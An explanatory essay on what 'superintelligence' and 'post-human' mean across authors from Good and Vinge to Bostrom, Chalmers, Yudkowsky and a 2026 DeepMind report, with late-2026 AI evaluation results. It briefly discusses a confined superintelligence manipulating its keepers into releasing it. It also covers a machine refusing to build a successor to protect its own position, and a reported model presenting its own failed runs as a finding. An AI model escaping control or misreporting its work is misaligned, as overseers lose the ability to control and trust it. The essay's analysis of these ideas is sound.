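# Post-human superintelligence: what the term means and how its assumptions differ across authors

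## What do "superintelligence" and "post-human" mean?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Post-human" means beyond the human condition, and writers use it both for people whom technology has changed beyond current human limits and for a non-human mind that has taken humanity's place. "Post-human superintelligence" can therefore mean either, and writers often switch between the two meanings without saying so.

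Speculation about such minds is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the passage. Turing thought that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, humans, as a species, should "feel greatly humbled".

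### From "ultraintelligent machine" to "superintelligence"

Fourteen years later Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, named and defined the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because chess is only one intellectual activity, and neither does a machine that matches the average person at everything. Since designing machines is also an intellectual activity, Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

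Good favoured building an ultraintelligent machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess at. He called the first one the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Nobody built one in the twentieth century, though Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would.

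The definition of superintelligence most writers now use comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent most of his career at Oxford. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. He left open how it would be built, and said it could be a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or a piece of cultured cortical tissue. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998), a draft he posted to a mailing list that August, added a human brain augmented with extra circuitry. Both texts also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Because the definition concerns what the intellect can do, a philosopher who denies that any computer could have experiences can still accept that a computer could be superintelligent.

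Bostrom's 1998 paper excludes companies and the scientific community from its definition of superintelligence, although they perform tasks that no individual can. He wrote that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition therefore also excludes society as a whole, where some writers, including some Marxists, look for superhuman intelligence.

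Bostrom reworded the definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a commentary for readers of the book, quotes the newer version, which calls an intellect superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The earlier version referred to "practically every field" and explicitly compared the intellect with the best human brains. Both versions require a large margin over humans across a broad range of domains, but later authors differ on how large that margin must be.

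### Vinge's "post-human era"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, forecast in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era* (Vinge, 1993), was written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. To avoid the charge that the date is always thirty years away, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so the period he named is not yet over.

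Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that one could fairly call the user superhuman. Biologists might also improve the natural human intellect. Only the first route leads to the kind of machine Good described. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and guessed that it was a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human case.

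Vinge bases his argument for a break in predictability on how fast different creatures solve problems. Animals adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which can only test solutions in the world itself. Humans can ask "what if" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests much faster again would be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and it would presumably create still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". As a symptom he pointed to his fellow science-fiction writers, who increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully. That is thin evidence, since it shows what one group of writers found hard to imagine.

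Vinge was confident that superhuman intelligence would arrive, but he thought the character of life afterwards was unpredictable. He argued that military, economic and even artistic competition would drive its development, so laws against it would only ensure that someone else built it first. He also expected confinement to fail, because a captive that thought a million times faster than its keepers would in time come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Good's machine would not remain anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge called a mind that merely runs faster than a human one "weakly" superhuman. Such a mind would still be human, so ordinary psychology would go some way towards predicting it. A "strongly" superhuman mind differs in quality, and he illustrated the gap by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run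 at high speed, would add up to any human insight. His claim about unpredictability therefore needs the strong kind, which he expected to include minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and grow or shrink to suit the problem.

Critics thought Vinge had overstated his case. The economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and collected the thirteen responses, with Vinge's answer, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. An open email debate followed in September 1998. In a message titled *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims, that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence and that this would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. Hanson (1998), in a message with the same title, found that wording hard to object to and concluded that Vinge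 did not literally mean "unknowable". Finney (1998) observed that people might be like ants to such minds and still predict some of their behaviour, since ants can predict some human behaviour. The claim that progress would be less understandable is much easier to defend than the claim that it would be unknowable. It also fits Vinge's own essay better, because he says a good deal there about what might follow.

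Vinge uses "post-human" to describe a period in which human minds no longer set the pace of change. He thought humans might become physically extinct, or that minds of roughly human ability might survive as components of larger ones, some of them doing nothing but signal processing. The best he could hope for was that humans would become "their own successors", with benign treatment for anyone who chose to stay unaltered.

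### Two senses of "post-human"

Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to move beyond present human limits, apply the word to individuals. More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, takes becoming posthuman to mean exceeding the limits of the human condition. The most exact statement of this transhumanist sense is in Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity, and a capacity is posthuman if it greatly exceeds the most that any current human can reach without new technological means. Bostrom listed three capacities, without claiming that the list is complete:

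- healthspan, the ability to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention as well as the ability to understand such things as music, humour and mathematics;
- emotion, the ability to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and to other people.

The definition compares a being with the human maximum rather than the average, so the person with the best memory alive is still human. The phrase about new technological means fixes that maximum at what people can reach today, since otherwise each medical advance would raise it. A being needs to exceed the maximum in only one capacity to count as post-human.

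That last condition is why a being can be post-human without being superintelligent. If a treatment stopped ageing, a woman who took it might be fit and working at 170, with the memory and judgement she had at forty. Bostrom reckons that some people already stay healthy and productive until about 70. The woman would have gone far past that, and past anything a person can reach unaided, so she would be posthuman on his definition. She would not be superintelligent, because a good mathematician would still beat her at mathematics. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a "repeating tape loop" than a person, and that it would have to grow in order to live indefinitely. Bostrom's definition does not depend on this claim about very long lives. It also leaves open whether such a life is desirable, though he goes on to argue that it could be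 very good for most people.

In the other sense, a non-human mind takes over the place that humanity held. The philosopher David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, credits Vinge with making philosophers consider a posthuman condition that succeeds the human one. Roden (2011) had already given the idea a general form in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, which holds that "wide descendants" of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. Wide descendants include things people make as well as their biological offspring. Roden writes "alteration" rather than "enhancement" because a successor need not be better by any human measure. Transhumanists usually have improvement in mind, although Bostrom grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

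A computer system that engineers built from scratch, without copying anyone's brain, would be superintelligent if it outperformed people by a wide margin in virtually every field. It would have no human ancestors in the ordinary sense, and no human would have been transformed into it. Roden's wide descent would still link it to humanity, because humans made it. It would be post-human in the succession sense if it came to direct the course of events in place of people, but not if people kept it under control, as Good hoped.

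The two senses of "posthuman" have overlapped since the 1990s. The *FAQ* that transhumanists were drafting in 1998 described a posthuman as a transformed and augmented "human successor", but allowed that posthumans might be completely synthetic. Its later version, *What is Transhumanism?*, by Bostrom and others, says that the word does not cover everything that comes after the human era or imply that humans are gone, but it also counts fully synthetic AIs as posthuman. Taken literally, Bostrom's 2008 definition includes such AIs too, since a machine with vastly superior reasoning has at least one posthuman capacity. On that reading every superintelligence is trivially posthuman, and the word no longer distinguishes a future in which people have changed from one in which something has displaced them. It is therefore safer to keep the transhumanist sense for altered humans.

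Scholars in the humanities have a third usage, which has little to do with the other two. *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026), for example, is about the "decentring" of the human, a change in how people think about their own importance that requires no new body or machine. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles means something completely different by "posthuman" than he does, and the transhumanist FAQ calls it a confusion to suppose that a new self-conception could make anyone posthuman.

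### Terms that travel with them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as a single human across most cognitive tasks. Many writers call this "human-level AI", a phrase Grace points out is ambiguous. It may mean a machine that can do the work at any price, or one that can do it for what a human would charge. A machine at least as good as a person at every skill would be far better at many of them, so the line between AGI and superintelligence is less sharp than the two names suggest.

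In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. If each round speeds up the next, so that capability rises far above the human level, the result is Good's intelligence explosion.

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. Some definitions include a speed. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

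"Singularity" has a loose meaning and a strict one. Vinge used it loosely, for the point after which human forecasts fail. In the 1950s, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported that John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, used the word in a similar way about technical progress in general. In the strict sense, a singularity is a vertical asymptote in a growth model, a date at which the curve goes to infinity. Growth at a constant rate never produces one, but growth whose rate rises in proportion to the size already reached does. Grace notes that the world economy grew in roughly that way for thousands of years, and that anyone who extrapolated from the millennium before 1950 would have expected an infinite economy in the late twentieth century. Instead, the trend broke. A steep curve also doesn't show that forecasts must fail. *What is Transhumanism?* observes that abrupt change and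 unpredictable change are logically distinct, and that each needs its own argument.

Good, Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky share what one may call the standard account, in which people build a system that becomes superintelligent as they, or the system itself, improve a capability called intelligence. "Dialectical" views form a looser family with no single founder or agreed definition. Their adherents draw on the German philosophers Hegel and Marx and see superintelligence as the product of a historical process driven by contradictions.

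## How far beyond humans must a system be to count?

Good, Vinge and Bostrom all put superintelligence well past the human level, but a usable threshold must also specify whom the system is compared with, on which tasks, and how large its lead must be. Definitions differ so much on these points that the strongest AI systems of late 2026 count as superintelligent under one definition in official use but under almost none of the others.

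### Bostrom's three forms and "strong" superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom described three forms superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A human brain emulated on a computer at a million times its normal speed would do about a thousand years of thinking in one working day. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human and is vastly smarter qualitatively. Bostrom compared its lead over humans with the human lead over elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees.

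The speed form is close to what Vinge called a "weakly" superhuman mind. The collective form relaxes Bostrom's 1998 exclusion of companies and the scientific community. Existing organisations still don't qualify, because they are among the current cognitive systems that a collective superintelligence must outperform. Whether a collective qualifies also depends on the date of the systems it is compared with. Bostrom remarked that humanity today, which is far larger and communicates better, could be approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago.

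Bostrom thought that any of these forms could eventually invent the technology to create the others, so all of them could reach the same results in the long run. They differ in what they can do directly. A collective does best on problems that divide into parts its members can solve in parallel. Quality matters most for problems that need an insight no number of ordinary minds would reach, however fast they ran, so Bostrom considered it the most capable form.

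Bostrom also set a higher threshold, "strong" superintelligence, which far exceeds the combined intellectual power of present-day humanity. In his account, a takeoff is complete only when a system reaches that level. (Vinge's "strongly" superhuman mind is a different idea, because it concerns the kind of thinking rather than a comparison with all of humanity.) The gap between Bostrom's two thresholds could be wide. A machine that greatly outperformed each individual person in nearly every field would be superintelligent, but it might still get less done than eight billion people dividing the work among themselves.

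### Chalmers's AI+ and AI++, and Yudkowsky's optimization

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" on its own means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, by any margin. AI++, which Chalmers equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

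Yudkowsky instead started from what intelligence does. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he treated it as the ability to push the world into states that rank high in the agent's own preferences. He measured a result by dividing the number of possible outcomes by the number at least as good as the one achieved, then taking the base-2 logarithm. If a room has 1,024 possible arrangements of furniture, someone who ends up with her favourite has exerted 10 bits of optimization. Someone who ends up with her 128th favourite has exerted 3 bits, since 1,024 divided by 128 is 8, or 2 to the power of 3.

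Yudkowsky defines intelligence as optimization that uses resources efficiently and works across domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to build what the other builds, whereas a human can study both and combine them. The measure has two weaknesses, since the number of bits depends on how one divides the world into outcomes, and scoring an agent requires knowing what it prefers.

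Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky founded, gave a plainer version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide intelligence into prediction, or anticipating what one will observe, and steering, or choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. A driver on the way to the airport predicts the traffic and steers towards the terminal. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem where there is room to do substantially better than humans. The last condition excludes tasks like noughts and crosses, in which a careful person already never loses.

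### The Legg-Hutter score and AIXI

None of these authors supplies a number by which to rank every possible mind. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two computer scientists, did so in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their formula, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score, π is the agent and μ is a task:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over all computable tasks μ

One can read it in steps:

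1. Take any task that a computer program could set. The program receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, which can total at most 1.
2. Work out V, the total reward the agent can expect on that task.
3. Find K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the task. This is the task's Kolmogorov complexity, and it measures how simple the task is.
4. Multiply the expected reward by 2 to the power of −K, so that each extra bit of complexity halves the task's weight.
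5. Do the same for every computable task and add up the results.

A two-task example shows the effect of the weights. If the tasks' shortest programs are 3 and 6 bits long, their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. Agent A earns 0.9 on the simple task and 0.2 on the complex one, for a total score of about 0.116. Agent B earns 0.5 and 1, for a total of about 0.078. A scores higher despite doing much worse on the complex task, because the simple task has eight times the weight.

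AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score, and he and Legg derived the measure from it. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, gives simpler hypotheses more initial credence, updates on what it observes, and picks the actions with the greatest expected long-run reward. A specialist can still beat it at a particular task, but no agent does better on the weighted average.

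Nobody can build AIXI or compute a real agent's exact score, because no computer can carry out either calculation. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can get closer to it with more computing time but never finish. They built a prototype test on this basis and used it to compare several simple artificial agents. The Legg-Hutter score is a continuous scale with humans somewhere on it and AIXI at the top, and it has no threshold for superintelligence.

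### Google DeepMind's bar

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which turns this continuum into a definition. The report places artificial general intelligence at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence, or ASI, must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. More concretely, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also finish sooner, say by a factor of ten or more, which would give it about a year or less.

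Limiting human experts to 2010 technology keeps the standard from rising as tools improve. Without a fixed date, people could, in the extreme case, match a superintelligence on any task by building one and letting it do the work. Experts with 2010 technology and a ten-year limit could not, in the report's judgement, build a superintelligence first. Bostrom's definition of a posthuman capacity needed a similar restriction.

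This bar is higher than Bostrom's general definition, which compares a system with humans rather than with an entire research field, and lower than his strong superintelligence. A collective can also meet it, since a single ASI may consist of millions of copies acting in parallel. The comparison is hypothetical, because nobody can assemble the experts and take away their newer tools, but it indicates a size of gap that researchers can reason about. That is enough for Genewein and colleagues to discuss four possible pathways from AGI to ASI.

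They considered a "human obsolescence" definition, on which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They rejected it partly because it may set a much higher bar. A machine can be far better than any human while people still add something to its work, and people who use AI to amplify their own abilities might keep contributing for a long time. In chess, teams of people and programs could still beat strong programs playing alone in the mid-2000s, years after a program had defeated the world champion.

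The other reason is that the name could lead readers to think people would have no role. Even if people could contribute no useful thinking, they would still be needed to direct a superintelligence towards results they find worthwhile. This objection is weaker because it concerns a conclusion readers might draw, not the threshold itself. An ASI also could not send signals faster than light, and it would have to wait for experiments it could not simulate accurately, so meeting the definition would not guarantee a cure for ageing.

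### Looser uses in public life

Politicians and executives use the word more loosely. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, published a letter promising everyone a "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would know its users well and help them pursue their goals or become better friends. The letter set no threshold. On the same day Zuckerberg told investors that Meta defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Taken literally, this requires more breadth than Bostrom's definition, since one exception would disqualify a system, but a smaller margin, since a tiny lead everywhere would be enough. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since warned of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

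In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. The call itself does not define superintelligence, but a preamble describes it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shortened this to AI "vastly more capable than humans". These descriptions are precise enough for a petition, but a law would need to specify the tasks and the margin. Because the law would restrict development, regulators would also have to apply the test to systems that do not exist yet.

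The loosest use of the term is in a US executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It instructs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The text, as it appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law. That definition covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set.

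The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities of current systems. Critics have objected that the word already had a meaning. One of them, Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, described that meaning in TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* in nearly the same words as Bostrom's 2014 definition. Giella reported that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, told followers that Congress would keep the term for a frontier model close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence".

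### The strongest systems of late 2026

Current AI is a good test of these definitions because its abilities are so uneven. AI systems have proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and have constructed a finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Genewein and colleagues list both results. In November 2026, however, the research group Epoch AI reported that none of six leading models had met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two models at the top of Epoch's benchmark index fell short of that standard on every task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the grading criteria, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

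An earlier round in October had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the limit on answer length set so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under study.

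| Definition | Do these systems qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2026 | Yes | They make predictions and decisions for human-set objectives |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | Epoch's tasks are intellectual activities, and employees do them better |
| Bostrom's 2014 definition | No | They have a large lead in some domains, but not in virtually all |
| Bostrom's strong superintelligence | No | They would have to far exceed all of humanity combined |
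| Chalmers's AI+ | Unclear | They beat the best mathematicians on some problems and trail an ordinary analyst on other tasks |
| Chalmers's AI++ | No | Nothing like the gap between a genius and a mouse separates them from people |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No | Planning and running a pilot study takes prediction and steering, and they do it worse than people |
| Legg-Hutter score | No verdict | It has no threshold, and nobody can compute it for a real system |
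| Genewein and colleagues | No | They fall short of one employee on some tasks, let alone 20,000 experts |
| Statement of October 2025 | No | They do not outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |

Epoch's count of the tasks that models can do leaves out basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 already produced an acceptable chart most of the time. The standard is demanding, since a score below 100% means that a manager would have sent the work back. Even so, two of the Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. A specialist research group expects more than a median person could deliver, so a model can fail Epoch's test and still be an AGI in DeepMind's sense.

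Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, defined AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and judged Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Results on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI completes a freelance project as well as a paid professional did, suggest that the remaining gap is large but closing quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for the older Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began.

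Bostrom's definition gives a clear answer here only because the models fall so far short of it. If they improve, the answer will depend largely on what one counts as a domain. AI might soon lead in virtually all academic subjects but in only a few jobs.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

The uneven record of these systems makes an old objection relevant again. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no general meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but we don't conclude that squirrels are smarter than people. In Kelly's view, a machine may beat humans at any number of particular abilities without being smarter overall, because no single scale ranks intelligence.

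Recent measurements give this some support. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split Epoch's index by subject and found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170, while Claude Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. Their successors differ more sharply. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the overall index. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with it there, but the two models were 17 points apart on Epoch's measure of real work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described GPT-6.2 Astra as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

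The objection affects some definitions more than others. Wang's "1000x smarter" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, and no such scale exists for intelligence. Chalmers's AI++ requires comparing the gap between a mouse and a genius with the gap between a genius and a machine. His AI+ requires only a ranking of humans and machines, but even that fails when each is better at different tasks.

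Definitions that compare performance task by task depend much less on an agreed single scale of intelligence. If a machine outperforms people on every task, it ranks higher however one weights the tasks. Bostrom's definition and DeepMind's come close to this, but both include the qualifier "virtually all", so a critic could still reverse the ranking by giving enormous weight to the few exceptions. Comparing task by task preserves the idea of superintelligence as an endpoint, but it doesn't determine which of two systems is more intelligent when each is better at some tasks, or whether a system that gains in mathematics and loses in judgement has moved closer to the endpoint.

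Legg and Hutter can answer that question because their score places every agent on a single scale. But the scale depends on how tasks are weighted, and their formula gives no neutral way to choose the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Genewein et al., 2025) welcomes their link between intelligence and decision making in many environments but rejects their reason for favouring simple tasks, which is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. A task's simplicity also depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program for it. The paper notes that researchers often treat this choice as irrelevant in the limit, because a fixed-length translator can convert any such language into any other, but concedes that it may matter in practice. Hutter had already gone further in *Bad Universal Priors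 and Notions of Optimality* (2015), where he and Jan Leike showed that the choice of language can drastically change how agents rank and concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

Chalmers proposed dropping the word "intelligence". He wrote that his argument for an intelligence explosion needs only some self-amplifying capacity, meaning that a system with more of it is correspondingly better at building systems with still more. The obvious candidate is the ability to design AI. Other abilities that people care about, such as scientific insight or planning, must then rise at least roughly along with it. The argument therefore needs no general scale of intelligence, but it does depend on a factual claim about which abilities improve together. The late-2026 results count somewhat against a tight link between abilities, since two models with nearly the same benchmark index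 produced work of very different quality, but Chalmers needs only a loose link.

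## Does superintelligence have to come from self-improvement?

Most definitions of superintelligence don't specify how it would arise. The best-known argument for expecting it, however, depends on machines that design better machines. Good sketched that argument in 1965, and Chalmers stated its premises explicitly in 2010. Other authors list several routes to superintelligence and treat self-improvement as one of them, or as mattering mainly in the later stages.

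### Good's argument

Good needed only two sentences for the argument. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
3. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to each one after it.

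*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives the reasoning behind step 2. The first machine can design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine that people can design. People designed the first machine, so the new one must be more intelligent than the first. The steps show that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much.

The scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no need to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost, a figure he did not explain.

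The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. He therefore allowed for both a machine that builds its successor and one that upgrades itself.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's version uses his three levels of machine intelligence. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

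- **Equivalence:** there will be human-level AI before long, which Chalmers takes to mean within centuries.
- **Extension:** if there is such AI, there will soon be AI+ (above every human). "Soon" means within decades.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, or superintelligence.

To support the equivalence premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it closely, and that a close emulation would be AI. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Even if intelligence evolves only by extraordinary luck, any beings who ask about it will find that it evolved on their planet, so its presence on Earth is weak evidence that the process is easy to repeat.

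The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning qualifies, because engineers can refine the learning algorithm and train for longer. Brain emulation does not clearly qualify, because a more accurate emulation of a brain is not necessarily more intelligent. Since people can make the improvements themselves, Chalmers's argument does not require self-improvement even for a machine more intelligent than every human.

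Self-improvement enters with the amplification premise, a stricter form of Good's argument. This premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, and he considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence has a scale on which percentages make sense. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase, which Chalmers offers as one possible mark of superintelligence. Good's three steps also allow the gains to shrink. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the improvements never end, but no machine is ever more than about 21% above the starting point.

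Chalmers defended the thesis by arguing that Turing and an average person differ fairly little in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. But the thesis requires the product itself to be a better designer, and the example does not show this, since Turing's computers could not design computers.

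A teacher in an audience at Berkeley showed how much the thesis matters by adapting Good's argument to teaching. A superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Since teaching teachers is a teaching activity, a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, though almost nobody would expect one. Chalmers, who told the story in his reply to 26 commentaries on the 2010 paper, suggested that pupils' brains set a limit, so a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. AI designers can change the hardware as well as the training, which is a reason to expect a higher limit for AI.

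In one of those commentaries, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument excludes shrinking gains by definition, because each new system must exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. His reply is correct, but it leaves open whether every system can create such a successor, which is the point in dispute. Chalmers accepted that this was unsettled and said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it.

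In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He still rejects the singularity hypothesis because he finds its assumptions about growth undersupported. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. For example, the number of drugs US regulators approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one by the 2000s. If AI research follows the same pattern, a designer who is 10% better may not find a design that is 10% better.

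Chalmers states the thesis generally, but his argument works even if it holds only for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

### What could stop the sequence

If the proportionality thesis failed, machines would lack the capacity to keep improving, whereas defeaters stop a system from using a capacity it has. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters are a lack of motivation to proceed or a motivation not to. People might lose interest in building AI+ or ban it, and an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was not in its interest, like the machine in Good's story.

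Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle. A defender of the argument could reply that one AI+ with a strong preference for building greater systems would be enough. Chalmers accepted this only if that system came first, because other AI+ systems might otherwise stop it from going further. When he discussed a government ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, since a ban would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed the technology first.

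Even if all three premises are true, the defeaters mean that the argument establishes only that superintelligence will arrive unless something intervenes. The probability of an intervention depends on politics and on what future machines prefer, neither of which is part of the argument.

### How much other authors rely on self-improvement

Yudkowsky gave self-improvement a larger role than Chalmers did. In 2001 he described a "seed AI", a program that people would design to understand and rewrite its own workings, so that most of its later ability would come from its own changes. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), Yudkowsky cared about improvement in a system's capacity to improve, rather than at its ordinary tasks. A seed AI could start well below the human level. Chalmers agreed that this was possible in principle, but said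 that humans are the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence, and that less intelligent systems may not have that capacity.

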